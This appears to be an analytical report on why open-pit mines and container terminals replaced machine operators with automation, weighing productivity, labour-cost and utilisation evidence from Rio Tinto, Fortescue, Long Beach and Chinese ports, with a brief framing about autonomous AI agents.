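# Why mines and ports removed human operators, and what this suggests about autonomous AI agents

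## What was automated in mines and container terminals, and how to measure the result

Autonomous haulage uses driverless trucks, controlled by central software, to carry ore and waste rock around an open-pit mine. Container terminal automation uses unmanned cranes and vehicles to move shipping containers between ship and land. The first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993, and the mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in Western Australia in 2008. Both technologies have since spread to several continents, but most mines and terminals still rely on operators, who each drive or steer one machine.

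Some forecasts predict that competition will push firms to let AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves) work without human approval, because firms that keep a person in the process will be slower and more expensive. Mining and port companies have already faced a similar choice, and they have run without operators long enough for the results to be studied. What their example suggests about AI depends on why they removed operators, which is hard to determine without first knowing what the machines took over and what "productivity" means in each industry.

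### The haul truck and what replaces its driver

In an open-pit mine, drill rigs bore holes into the rock, explosives break it up, and excavators load the pieces into trucks. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) describes this process in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia where summer temperatures regularly pass 40°C and companies fly their workers in and out. A haul truck there can carry 360 tonnes and weighs more than 250 tonnes empty.

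*Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025) divides a truck's repeating work cycle into six states: waiting to load, loading, hauling, waiting to unload, unloading, and driving back empty. In each cycle, a person or a system has to decide which crusher or waste dump the full truck goes to and which shovel it returns to when empty. Less automated mines mostly make both decisions in advance by assigning each truck to one shovel and one dump. This stops working well when a shovel has to wait for blasting or a road closes for repair.

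A driver keeps the truck on the road, avoids other vehicles, stops for obstacles and goes where the mine needs the truck next. Different pieces of equipment take over these jobs. Rio Tinto's trucks follow pre-defined GPS courses along the haul roads and through intersections, and the system tracks the position, speed and direction of other vehicles at all times. To detect obstacles, driverless trucks can carry lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and infrared cameras. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) credits these sensors with making round-the-clock work possible. Pits are difficult for them because the retaining wall beside a haul road is made of the same material as the road, which leaves no sharp edge to detect.

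Dispatch software makes two routing decisions for each truck. In the set-up that *OpenMines* (2024) simulates, the truck sends a request as it leaves the parking area and the software picks a loading point. Once the truck is loaded, the software picks a place to dump. Software can send the same orders to a human driver, so a mine that installs better dispatching and driverless trucks together cannot attribute the whole improvement to removing drivers.

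The site also makes automation easier. A mining company controls who enters its pit, so the trucks don't encounter cyclists or strangers' cars, and the company can put a tracking device on every vehicle inside. *OpenMines* cites good light and an unblocked signal as other favourable conditions.

People remain in the system, but in a different role. Rio Tinto describes its trucks as run by "a supervisory system and a central controller, rather than a driver". A controller watches many trucks on screens and steps in when one needs help. The controller can work far from the mine; Leung and colleagues mention a remote operations centre in Perth, the state capital. Rio Tinto's description doesn't give the number of trucks per controller, which determines how much of the drivers' wage bill disappears.

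### A container's path from ship to gate

A container terminal transfers containers between ships and trucks or trains. When an import arrives, dockworkers on the ship release the lashings that hold the container down. A quay crane lifts it ashore, a vehicle carries it to the storage yard, and a second crane stacks it. Hours or days later, that second crane loads it onto a truck, which leaves through the gate. Exports follow the same steps in reverse.

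*Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2022) calls a terminal semi-automated if stacking in the yard is unmanned but the vehicles between quay and yard are manned, and fully automated if both are unmanned.

| Step | Conventional | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlashing on the ship | Dockworkers | Dockworkers | Dockworkers |
| Ship to quay | Operator in the crane | Usually an operator in the crane | Operator in the crane or at a remote desk |
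| Quay to yard | Manned vehicle | Manned vehicle | Unmanned vehicle |
| Stacking in the yard | Manned machine | Unmanned machine | Unmanned machine |
| Gate | Clerks or sensors | Clerks or sensors | Clerks or sensors |

The typical stacking machine is a gantry crane on rails that run at right angles to the quay. One end of each stack faces the ship and the other faces the road trucks. This keeps outside drivers away from the unmanned vehicles on the quay side and makes the yard a closed site, like the pit. The unmanned vehicles are often automated guided vehicles, flat carriers that can reach six metres per second. The first generation followed fixed tracks on the terminal floor, while the newest steer by GPS and run on batteries. Some terminals, mainly in Australia and the United States, instead use unmanned straddle carriers, tall machines that carry and stack containers.

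Terminals described as "fully automated" can still have human crane operators. Knatz and colleagues point out that the remote-controlled quay cranes in Rotterdam, Shanghai and Qingdao have operators who work at desks. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis add that one remote operator can handle several cranes, so remote control can still save labour. Some equipment needs an operator only to guide the container through "the final inches" of a move, according to *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body attached to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that, strictly speaking, no terminal was yet fully automated, as Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reported.

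A terminal can also count as semi-automated when only part of its site is automated. At Antwerp Gateway, which has this label, automated cranes worked on only about a third of the site from 2006, and manned straddle carriers served the rest. The classification doesn't cover gates, although cameras that read container numbers have replaced clerks at many otherwise conventional terminals.

### How far it has spread

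Ports began automating before mines did, but slowly at first. The 1993 terminal in Rotterdam, ECT Delta SeaLand, combined guided vehicles with automated stacking cranes from the outset. Singapore's port company PSA opened a semi-automated terminal in 1999, and at the end of the century those two were the only automated terminals in the world. Knatz and colleagues count six more by the financial crisis of 2008, another twelve by 2012, and about forty in the following decade. Two projects, at Thamesport near London and in Copenhagen, were cancelled. *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*, part of the online textbook *Port Economics, Management and Policy*, attributes the slow start to unproven equipment and high capital cost, and the later growth to standard designs and falling prices.

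Adoption in mines followed a similar curve fifteen years later. In 2013 the equipment maker Caterpillar delivered its first driverless fleets to two iron-ore mines in Western Australia, Fortescue's Solomon and BHP's Jimblebar. By early 2018, ten years after its first trials, Rio Tinto ran about 20 per cent of its nearly 400 Pilbara trucks without drivers. By September 2022 more than 550 trucks on three continents used Caterpillar's system, in copper, gold, coal and oil-sands mines as well as iron ore, according to Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022). The early buyers had fleets of more than 70 trucks, but by 2022 the company thought automation could be profitable for fleets of fewer than 15. Mines can also convert trucks they already own. At Roy Hill, another Pilbara iron-ore mine, a converted fleet of 78 has moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous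 trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Komatsu, Caterpillar's Japanese rival, commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada, according to Pitts (2026).

The largest recent change is in China. *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), by the data firm GlobalData, counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. GlobalData's count for China was 562 in 2024 and 2,090 in 2025, according to the trade site Mining Technology. One Chinese coal mine, Baishihu, has 420. Australia's count rose only from 927 to 1,024 between 2024 and 2025. Any explanation of driverless trucks based on Australian wages and distances must also account for the growth in China.

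The total of 5,684 is an upper bound on driverless trucks, because GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. A world total of haul trucks, needed to turn this count into a share, is harder to find. The nearest substitute covers more types of machine. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025), using GlobalData figures, reports that autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines made up 4.2 per cent of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders in late 2025, up from less than 1 per cent in 2020. For haul trucks in Australia, the share was already well over 10 per cent.

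Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 76 terminals with some automated cargo handling (77 on a companion page), out of about 850 main terminals. They make up 9.0 per cent of terminals but 14.7 per cent of total terminal area, because companies have tended to automate the big ones. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* splits a nearly identical set into 49 semi-automated terminals, 16 fully automated ones, and 10 that he calls completely automated because their quay cranes are also remote-controlled or automated. So about 26 terminals in the world do both the stacking and the yard transport without operators on the machines.

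In 2021 the International Transport Forum counted 53 automated terminals, while Knatz and colleagues counted 62 in operation. The counts differ partly because some leave out terminals that have automated only part of their site. The 62 terminals were just under 5 per cent of a world total of about 1,300. By 2025 that number had grown by less than a quarter, to 76, which would be about 6 per cent of 1,300. The share seems to have nearly doubled mostly because the 2025 figure uses a smaller world total.

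Chinese official figures don't match these international counts. China had 60 automated terminals in operation as of 2025, a vice minister of transport said in Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). Half of them handle containers. The 2021 list had only six container terminals in China, including Hong Kong. An increase of 24 in China cannot fit within a worldwide increase of 14, so either the ministry uses a looser definition or the international inventory misses many Chinese terminals. The inventory is probably incomplete, according to the textbook. Either way, the number is clearly rising. Another ministry official expects more than 90 automated terminals of all kinds by the end of the 2026–2030 plan, according to *中国发布丨我国已经建成自动化码头60座 设备控制系统等打破国外技术垄断* (2026), a report on the Chinese state news site 中国网.

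### Four measures that often share one name

Mining companies typically cite productivity gains of 10 to 30 per cent from autonomous equipment, according to the GlobalData analyst whom Robarts quotes. Gains in what? A truck can move more tonnes in an hour, or work more hours, or need fewer people, and companies call each of these productivity. GAO uses the word for something else again, "the amount of work performed". Four separate measures avoid the muddle:

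- Machine rate is output per hour that a machine is working, such as crane moves per hour or tonnes per truck-hour.
- Utilisation is the number of hours in a year that a machine actually works.
- Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour of work.
- Unit cost is total cost per container or per tonne, including the cost of capital.

Yearly output equals the number of machines times machine rate times utilisation. A site has a productivity advantage when it produces more with the same machines and ground, through a higher machine rate or more operating hours. A smaller wage bill alone does not count.

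Labour productivity is the measure to be most careful with, because removing operators raises it almost by definition. For example, a container yard might have ten vehicles that each work 5,000 hours a year and move 10 containers an hour, for a total of 500,000 containers a year. If the yard employs 60 people, including 50 operators (five per vehicle, to cover all the shifts), it moves about 8,300 containers per worker.

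Now the company replaces the 50 operators with ten supervisors and technicians, leaving a staff of 20. The driverless vehicles are slower, at 9 containers an hour each, and work the same hours as before. Output falls by a tenth, to 450,000 containers. Labour productivity rises to 22,500 containers per worker, 2.7 times the old figure, even though each vehicle moves fewer. To get back to 500,000 containers at the lower rate, each vehicle would have to work about 5,560 hours a year. A slower machine can therefore produce more in a year if it works enough extra hours, so its hourly rate alone is a poor measure of the result.

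Whether the company gains depends on its cost per container. Suppose each worker costs $80,000 a year and everything else costs $5.2 million. The manned yard then spends $10 million a year, or $20 per container. The driverless yard saves $3.2 million in wages but handles fewer containers, so its cost per container stays at or below $20 only if the new equipment adds no more than $2.2 million a year. If each worker costs $20,000 instead, the equipment can add only $160,000 a year before the driverless yard's cost per container exceeds the manned yard's. The same machines, though slower than the ones they replace, could therefore be worth buying in a high-wage port but not in a low-wage one.

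### The claim under test

The claim is that companies removed operators mainly because of labour cost, remoteness, bargaining power and predictability, and less because driverless machines clearly produced more. Labour cost means wages and the other costs of employing someone. Remoteness means the added expense and difficulty of getting workers to a distant site and housing them there. Bargaining power is workers' ability to stop work or to win rent, which is pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Predictability means less variation from one hour or shift to the next.

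These drivers overlap. Remoteness and bargaining power both raise labour cost, so a manager who says "we did it to save on labour" may be describing any of the three. Steadier operation can also let a machine work more hours, which is a productivity gain. Only the part of the benefit that makes output less variable without raising the total supports the claim about predictability.

If a productivity edge drove adoption, unmanned sites should outproduce similar manned ones, and companies should have automated low-wage sites about as readily as high-wage ones. If the claim is right, adoption should follow wages, distance and union strength, even where machines do no better than people. The claim also leaves out safety, which was among the most important reasons to automate in the survey of terminal managers in *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023).

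## Are automated container terminals more productive?

Automated container terminals are probably not more productive, if "productive" means moving more containers per crane per hour. According to most accounts from inside the industry, their cranes work at the same pace as cranes elsewhere, or slower. There is better evidence that they need less labour per container and fit more containers onto the same land. But very little of this evidence consists of published measurements, because terminal companies rarely release their operating data. Researchers have had to rely on surveys, interviews, port-wide statistics, and two studies funded by opposite sides of a labour dispute.

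### What people in the industry report

The most widely repeated numbers come from McKinsey's *The future of automated ports*, which surveyed more than 40 people in 2017, over three-quarters of them senior executives or managers. They worked at leading ports in China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, at equipment and software suppliers, at shipping companies and in universities. Respondents expected automation to cut operating expenses by 25 to 55 per cent and raise productivity by 10 to 35 per cent. They reported that at existing automated ports, operating expenses had fallen by only 15 to 35 per cent and productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent.

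It isn't clear what the respondents meant by productivity. McKinsey treats a quay crane's gross moves per hour as a key indicator. It quotes an executive of a global port company who put the average in the low 20s at fully automated terminals and the high 30s at many conventional ones, a gap of roughly 40 per cent. That is far wider than the respondents' 7 to 15 per cent. Either the executive picked an extreme comparison or the other respondents had a broader measure in mind.

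The credit-rating agency Moody's gave a smaller gap in 2019. According to Supply Chain Dive, it put automated terminals at 25 to 30 crane moves per hour and conventional ones at 30 to 40, so the automated midpoint is about a fifth lower. These numbers also seem to come from the industry. *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), a UCLA Labor Center study that the California legislature ordered, says "certain terminal operators" had acknowledged them to Moody's.

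At most automated terminals a person still controls the quay cranes, but their measured rate can fall because gross moves per hour includes the time a crane spends waiting. If the unmanned vehicle that should collect the next container is late, the crane stands idle, however good its operator is. McKinsey makes a similar point about automated ports in general, saying that they can't contain a problem at one step the way a conventional port can. The quay crane's rate therefore reflects the whole chain from ship to stack, which makes it a reasonable test of the automation behind the crane.

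GAO found too few studies published since 2018 to support broad conclusions, and the data it requested on the effects of automation wasn't available. It therefore relied on the opinions it gathered in 34 interviews with port authorities, terminal companies, equipment vendors, unions and others. Most interviewees (at least 23, as GAO defines "most") said automation can increase a terminal's capacity and make it more efficient. A few (3 to 11) said automated equipment can be slower than conventional machinery.

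The minority had more specific evidence. Two terminal companies, one American and one foreign, told GAO that after several years their automated equipment was still slower and less productive than conventional equipment, which they hadn't expected. Both had already had the settling-in time that defenders of low crane rates often say a new terminal needs. Other interviewees gave reasons why automated equipment might stay slower. Rain or fog can block a camera's view when a person in the cab could still see. Automated equipment also stops when something happens outside its programming, and it may break down more often.

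Interviewees were much more positive about software and sensors than about unmanned cranes and vehicles. A terminal can install process automation, such as automated gates, without removing any crane operators or drivers, and most interviewees told GAO that it had improved performance.

A 2021 review by the International Transport Forum concluded that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", according to Hansa. The review found that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more than automation, and that remote-controlled quay cranes had mixed results.

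### How a survey answer became a measurement

"Not more productive" is a weaker claim than "7 to 15 per cent less productive", but later writers have often treated them as the same. The confusion starts in McKinsey's article, which reports in one passage that practitioners "think" automated ports are generally less productive, and states as fact in another that productivity falls by 7 to 15 per cent.

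*Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022) repeated the range and attributed it to "studies of actual outcomes" by Moody's, McKinsey and the Forum. The trade paper Transport Topics covered that work in *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*, which attributed the figure to the Forum alone. The UCLA Labor Center then wrote of "observed productivity losses" of 7 to 15 per cent at ports around the world, citing an unpublished study by a Los Angeles development agency. The figure reached an academic journal in 2025, when *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) cited McKinsey for "an 11% drop in efficiency", the midpoint of the range.

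Repeated citations of the number probably all trace back to one survey of about 40 people. The number may still be right. Moody's crane rates and the two companies that spoke to GAO point in the same direction, and companies that have spent hundreds of millions on equipment have little reason to understate its performance. But only the survey supports the size of the loss, so the number can't be treated as a measured effect.

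### Statistical comparisons of whole ports

Because terminal data are missing, some researchers compare ports instead. They usually use data envelopment analysis, which scores each port against the best performers with similar resources. For each port, the method finds the mix of other ports that handles the most containers with no more quay, land and cranes. If that mix handles more containers than the port does, the port's score is its own traffic divided by the mix's. A port scores 0.40 if the mix handles 2.5 times its traffic, and 1 if no mix can beat it. The researchers then use regression to test whether more automated ports score higher.

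*Port activity and technical efficiency* (Ghiara and Tei, 2021) found that a port's range, the group of neighbouring ports it belongs to, was a more important factor in its efficiency than automation. The paper described technology as a "viable second option" for raising efficiency and called its results preliminary.

Tsagkaris and Moschovou applied the same approach to 20 Mediterranean ports that each handled at least 800,000 TEU in 2023. (A TEU, or twenty-foot equivalent unit, is the standard measure of container traffic; a forty-foot container counts as two.) The inputs were quay length, land area, quay cranes and yard cranes. They then estimated

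efficiency = β₀ + β₁(automation index) + β₂(TEU per ship call) + β₃(TEU per worker) + β₄(revenue) + error

and ran it again without revenue. The coefficient on automation was −0.04 in the first version and −0.08 in the second. They had standardised the variables, so a port one standard deviation higher on the automation index scored 0.04 to 0.08 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient on TEU per ship call was about +0.19. How much cargo each ship brought therefore had a much stronger link with efficiency than automation did.

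This result is weaker evidence about removing operators than the title suggests. The automation index rates ports on five criteria, including AI software and participation in sustainability research. Alexandria is in the more automated of the two groups because of its terminal software, automated gates and electronic paperwork, yet it has one of the lower efficiency scores, 0.40. The regression also holds TEU per worker constant, although that is what removing operators changes most directly. Tsagkaris and Moschovou warn that the coefficients show relationships, not causes. Their result is best read as a failure to find any quick gain from port technology in general.

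### The case for automation from Los Angeles and Long Beach

The strongest opposing evidence comes from two neighbouring Californian ports, where automated and conventional terminals operate under the same labour contract. TraPac, in Los Angeles, spent $700 million on partial automation, and Long Beach Container Terminal spent $1.4 billion on full automation. As contract talks approached in 2022, employers and the dockworkers' union each produced a study of the two terminals.

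The Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for shipping and terminal companies, commissioned Nacht and Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022). It also supplied much of the data, some of it unpublished, as it acknowledges in its *Summary* (2022). Flaming and Burns wrote the rival study with a grant from the dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). Flaming told Transport Topics that the union had no say in the content. Atkinson (2024), in *Strike at U.S. Ports Brought Debate Over Automation Front and Center*, wrote that the research "appears to have split along the lines of vested interests".

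Nacht and Henry's best evidence is that the two automated terminals handled an average of 510 TEU per acre between January 2020 and February 2022, while the conventional terminals in the two ports handled about 350. A plausible reason is that automated cranes can stack containers closer together, which a few of the people who spoke to GAO confirmed. According to Supply Chain Dive, Moody's also expected automated terminals to handle 10,000 TEU per acre or more, compared with a norm of 5,000 to 7,000.

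The Californian terminals fall well short of that. If the 510 is a monthly average, as it appears to be, they handle about 6,100 TEU per acre per year, which is within Moody's range for conventional terminals. They beat their neighbours, but those neighbours used land less intensively than Moody's norm. Long Beach Container Terminal also had a better site. The port built it from two much older terminals and 55 acres of new landfill, with three large berths and room for some of the biggest ships, according to USC Dornsife's *Automated Container Terminals*. A terminal with that layout might well have outperformed its neighbours even if it had kept operators on every machine.

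Truck drivers also get in and out of automated terminals faster. In late 2018, an average visit took 66 to 72 minutes at TraPac, compared with 90 across Southern California's terminals. Using truckers' own tracking data, FreightWaves reported later day-shift figures of 49 minutes at TraPac and 79 across the port, and consistently short visits at Long Beach Container Terminal. A semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, near New York, reported visits of under an hour when some nearby terminals took about two hours, according to TraPac's *LAX Automated Ports Help Carriers Get in and Out of Facilities Faster*.

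This is an improvement for truckers, but it's hard to tell how much of it comes from removing operators. TraPac's figures include the part of its site that isn't automated. GAO found that the Port of Virginia shortened truck visits with automated gates and a reservation system, neither of which requires unmanned cranes.

Nacht and Henry also write that the automated terminals processed containers "twice as fast" as the others. The chart behind this claim plots TEU per hour of ILWU labour, so it measures labour productivity, not crane speed.

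The two studies' findings on jobs differ, but they can both be true. Nacht and Henry found that paid ILWU hours at the automated terminals rose 31.5 per cent between 2015 and 2021, against 13.9 per cent at the conventional ones. Flaming and Burns calculated that automation eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two automated terminals in 2020 and 2021. The automated terminals' share of the two ports' containers rose from 9 per cent in 2013 to about 18 per cent, mostly because cargo moved there from conventional terminals, according to the UCLA Labor Center's summary of the union-funded work. Hours rose at the automated terminals because they handled more cargo, while the harbour as a whole needed fewer hours than it would have without automation.

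The employers' own figures show the same thing. The number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by 31.5 per cent, so each container took at least 34 per cent fewer paid hours (1.315 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.66). The saving in total labour is somewhat smaller, because the paid hours leave out mechanics, and automated equipment needs more of them. Neither study compares crane rates, so there is almost no evidence on whether the cranes work faster at these terminals, the best-documented automated pair in the United States.

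### Do the newest Chinese terminals change the picture?

Much of this evidence is old. McKinsey ran its survey just before Shanghai opened a fully automated terminal, and Moody's figures date from 2019. ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency* reports that Majoral, Reyes and Saurí reviewed academic research and industry data in 2023 and also found lower productivity at automated terminals, but expected future technology to fix the problem. PortNews' *Automation?* reported that CENIT, the research centre Saurí directs, reached a similar conclusion in a study for two international federations of dockworkers' unions. If newer technology has fixed the problem, the results should show up first in China.

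The Diplomat (2025) counted 18 automated container terminals in China and another 27 under construction or being upgraded. It also presents Yangshan, in Shanghai, as a fully automated port that handled more than 50 million containers in a year, compared with 9.6 million at Long Beach. That comparison can't be right. The UCLA Labor Center lists 30 quay cranes at Yangshan's automated terminal. To handle 50 million TEU in a year, each crane would have to move about 190 TEU an hour without stopping, which is several times what any rate in this section would allow. Fifty million is roughly the total for all of Shanghai's terminals, most of which have people on the machines.

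International rankings also don't show whether automated terminals are more productive. The World Bank's Container Port Performance Index, which ranks ports by how long ships spend in them, puts East Asian ports at the top. But it ranks whole ports, and a large Chinese port contains both automated and conventional terminals. According to the UCLA Labor Center, only about half of the nine Asian ports among the world's ten busiest use any automated cargo-handling equipment.

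RealClearMarkets' *Protecting US Ports From Automation Is Bad for the Ports* (2024) cites the index's rankings of American ports as an argument for automating. Charleston, the highest-ranked US port, came 53rd of more than 400, while Los Angeles came 373rd and Long Beach 375th. But Charleston has no automated terminal, and Los Angeles and Long Beach both do, so the rankings can't support the conclusion that automation speeds ports up. They don't prove that it slows ports down either, since most terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach are conventional and the pandemic backlog hit both ports unusually hard.

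Crane rates from an automated Chinese terminal and a manned one in the same port, over the same months and with similar ships, would settle the question. Without such figures, the newest terminals are a good reason to doubt that the old deficits still apply everywhere, but they don't show that unmanned terminals are now more productive. The building boom doesn't show this either. Port executives claim that automation cut labour costs at Yangshan by 70 per cent, and a saving that size could justify a terminal whose cranes were no faster, as could state backing.

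### Why a fair comparison is so hard

A lack of published evidence makes it hard to compare the productivity of automated and conventional terminals. The Forum found that companies seldom publish evaluations of their automation projects and urged them to start, Hansa reported. Even if they did, it would still be hard to find two terminals that differ only in whether people drive the machines.

The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity* stresses that building an automated terminal on empty land is very different from converting a working one. A new site can have a yard designed around its machines, but a terminal being converted has to keep serving ships during the work, often with old and new equipment side by side. Auckland is the worst case on record. According to the UCLA Labor Center, its port had been the most productive in Oceania before it introduced automation in 2016, then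 struggled with congestion and abandoned the project in 2022. The dockworkers' international federation published an estimate that the failed project cost the port and the wider economy $1.2 billion. Comparisons therefore overstate the benefits of automation when they set a new automated terminal against an old manned one, and understate them when they use a half-finished conversion.

The type of traffic also matters, but experts disagree about which type suits automation better. Some ports mainly transfer containers between ships (transhipment), while others mainly move them between ships and the trucks and trains that serve the surrounding region. The Forum thought the second kind suited automation better, because their volumes are steadier and automated terminals handle peaks badly. People who spoke to GAO argued that transhipment suits it better, because ship-to-ship moves are simpler.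 Singapore's port officials said this was a key consideration in their decision to automate. If both effects are real, a comparison between Singapore and Los Angeles does not separate them from the effect of automation.

### What the evidence supports for each measure

Machines at automated terminals probably work at the same rate as those at manned terminals, or more slowly. Every direct comparison of quay cranes in this report favours the manned terminals, although all of them rely on information from companies. Automation has not been shown to increase the rate in general, and recent Chinese terminals are the most likely exception.

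Moody's argued that longer hours could make up for slower automated cranes. At the midpoints of its ranges, an automated crane would have to work 27 per cent more hours to match a conventional one. But a quay crane can only work when a ship is alongside, and many manned terminals already run day and night. One person told the UCLA Labor Center that most of the ten busiest ports worked around the clock, while only a few were automated. Automation makes night work cheaper but doesn't increase the amount of cargo, and companies in Los Angeles and Long Beach already have an overnight shift available that they staff only when there is enough cargo. Some of GAO's interviewees also said that trucks don't want to come at all hours and that warehouses close.

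**Labour productivity** has risen, often by a lot, and employers and unions agree that it has. At Patrick's terminal in Sydney, the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years of automation. As the container yard example showed, labour productivity would rise this way even if the machines got slower.

The strongest case that automated terminals produce more is in output per acre, which none of the four measures captures directly. Higher output per acre is most valuable in a port that can't expand. But the terminal managers whom Knatz and colleagues surveyed ranked scarce land among their least important reasons for automating.

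Whether automation lowers unit costs depends on the place. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal justifies its extra capital cost only if its operating expenses are 25 per cent below those of a conventional terminal, or if productivity rises 30 per cent while operating expenses fall 10 per cent. The midpoint of the savings its respondents reported was 25 per cent, so a typical automated terminal would about break even if its output held up. But if output also falls by 11 per cent, the midpoint of the reported range, operating expenses per container drop by only 16 per cent (0.75 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.84). The terminal would then fall slightly short of breaking even, which fits McKinsey's finding that returns at some automated ports were up to one percentage point below an industry norm of about 8 per cent.

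Automation can be profitable where wages and volumes are high enough. Moody's put labour at about half of a terminal's costs and expected automation to reduce labour needs by 40 to 70 per cent, which would save 20 to 35 per cent of total costs before paying for the equipment. One of GAO's interviewees thought a terminal needed at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to earn a return, more than most American ports handle. A few American ports and terminal companies expected to wait 10 to 20 years or longer to recover their investment, by which time the machines would be due for replacement. The Forum also found that local labour costs and the number of workers replaced strongly affect whether automation lowers the cost of handling a container.

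## Are driverless mines more productive?

Driverless mines are probably more productive, in that each truck moves more rock in a year than a manned truck would. Rio Tinto and its Pilbara neighbour Fortescue, two of the earliest adopters, have reported gains of 12 to more than 30 per cent. These reports are the strongest evidence against the claim that companies removed operators mainly for reasons other than output. At ports, by contrast, some terminal companies admitted that their automated equipment was slower.

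But most of the gain seems to come from longer hours, not faster trucks. Driverless trucks don't have to stop for breaks or shift changes. How true the claim is for mines depends on whether those extra hours count as higher productivity or as a saving on labour.

### What the mining companies have reported

In 2015 Rio Tinto announced that its driverless trucks were 12 per cent more productive than its manned fleet and had cut load-and-haul costs (the cost of digging up broken rock and trucking it away) by 13 per cent, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto IT investment unlocks cost, productivity gains*. Rob Atkinson, who led the company's productivity work, said in MIT Technology Review's *Mining 24 Hours a Day with Robots* (2016) that the trucks were roughly 15 per cent cheaper to run than manned ones. Rio Tinto (2018) estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than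 a conventional one, with load-and-haul costs per tonne about 15 per cent lower.

Fortescue's numbers vary more. The company expected a 38 per cent improvement from its Caterpillar trucks but was getting only 13 to 15 per cent, according to Dyson, in *Cost crunching*. iTnews' *Fortescue reveals automated truck gains* cites an annual report in which the company claimed 20 per cent at the Solomon mines. By 2020, with 168 trucks converted, Fortescue was reporting an improvement of more than 30 per cent over "traditional driver-operated fleets", according to *Fortescue Metals hits automation milestone*.

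More recent figures come mostly from manufacturers. Komatsu, which sells the trucks, reports a maximum productivity improvement of 15% and load-and-haul savings of more than 15%, according to the trade magazine Skillings.

All these figures come from companies that had bought the technology or were selling it, and none came with the tonnages and hours needed to check them. Rio Tinto was also defending a $7.2 billion technology programme when it published the 2015 results. The figures could still be right, but there are a few specific reasons to think they overstate how productive the driverless trucks are.

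One is the age of the trucks. Rio Tinto didn't start running converted trucks until 2018, so the driverless trucks in its 2017 comparison had all been driverless from the start. They were probably newer than the average manned truck, and newer trucks break down less. Fortescue converted trucks that had previously had drivers, so it could have avoided this problem by comparing the same trucks before and after conversion, but it didn't specify whether it had done so.

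Dispatch software is another source of the productivity gains, and it can direct manned trucks just as well. Flannery reported in *Balancing the load* that industry experts were also seeing productivity gains in manned fleets with the latest fleet-management systems.

A rough check on Rio Tinto's claims is inconclusive. About 75 of the company's 370 Pilbara trucks were driverless in early 2017, according to Flannery, and Rio Tinto says its driverless fleet moved about a quarter of the material that year. If a fifth of the trucks moved a quarter of the material, each driverless truck moved about 30 per cent more than a manned one. But if "about a quarter" means 22 per cent, the advantage shrinks to 11 per cent. In its 2018 announcement, Rio Tinto also put the driverless share of the fleet at 25 per cent, apparently counting trucks due later that year. Using that share, the advantage disappears.

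### More hours or faster trucks?

A truck's yearly output is its machine rate times its utilisation. Splitting the gain between the two requires expressing the 700 hours as a percentage of a manned truck's hours, but Rio Tinto didn't publish that figure.

Langford, writing in the same trade magazine, gives a benchmark of 16.5 to 18.5 hours a day for manned trucks in 2026. That is 6,020 to 6,750 hours a year, so 700 more hours would be an increase of 10 to 12 per cent. The conversion is rough because it applies a general 2026 benchmark to one company's 2017 fleet. If Rio Tinto's manned trucks worked fewer hours than the benchmark, the percentage would be higher.

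Rio Tinto's iron-ore chief executive put the productivity gain at 15 per cent in 2017, according to Flannery. If he meant tonnes per truck, and hours rose by 11 per cent, then

1.15 = 1.11 × (change in machine rate)

and the machine rate rose by less than 4 per cent. With the 12 per cent gain from 2015, it rose by about 1 per cent. Either way, longer hours account for at least two-thirds of the improvement.

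Langford's benchmarks support the same conclusion. In them, driverless trucks work 20.5 to 22 hours a day and move 4.2 to 4.8 million tonnes a year, compared with 3.5 to 4 million for manned trucks. At the midpoints, both kinds of truck move about 580 to 590 tonnes per working hour, so the entire 20 per cent gain comes from working more hours. The driverless trucks work nearly 1,400 more hours a year, about twice the difference Rio Tinto reported.

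Atkinson's explanation to MIT Technology Review fits this split. Driverless trucks work more hours because they don't stop for shift changes or toilet breaks. They are also more consistent at tasks such as pulling up for loading, which saves seconds or minutes each time and slightly raises the machine rate.

A mine can gain only a limited number of hours by removing drivers. Eustace, Bobbermen and Hronsky (2021), who simulated a mine's haulage system, list shift changes, breaks, refuelling, daily servicing, planned maintenance and breakdowns as reasons manned trucks are out of service. Removing the driver eliminates only the shift changes and breaks.

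Fortescue's larger productivity gains are hard to explain by longer hours alone. A truck that already works 16.5 to 18.5 hours a day would have to work 21.5 to 24 hours to produce 30 per cent more, and 23 hours or more to produce the 38 per cent more that Fortescue expected. That would leave little or no time for refuelling and repairs. Either Fortescue's manned trucks had worked unusually short hours, or something else also improved, such as dispatching or road conditions.

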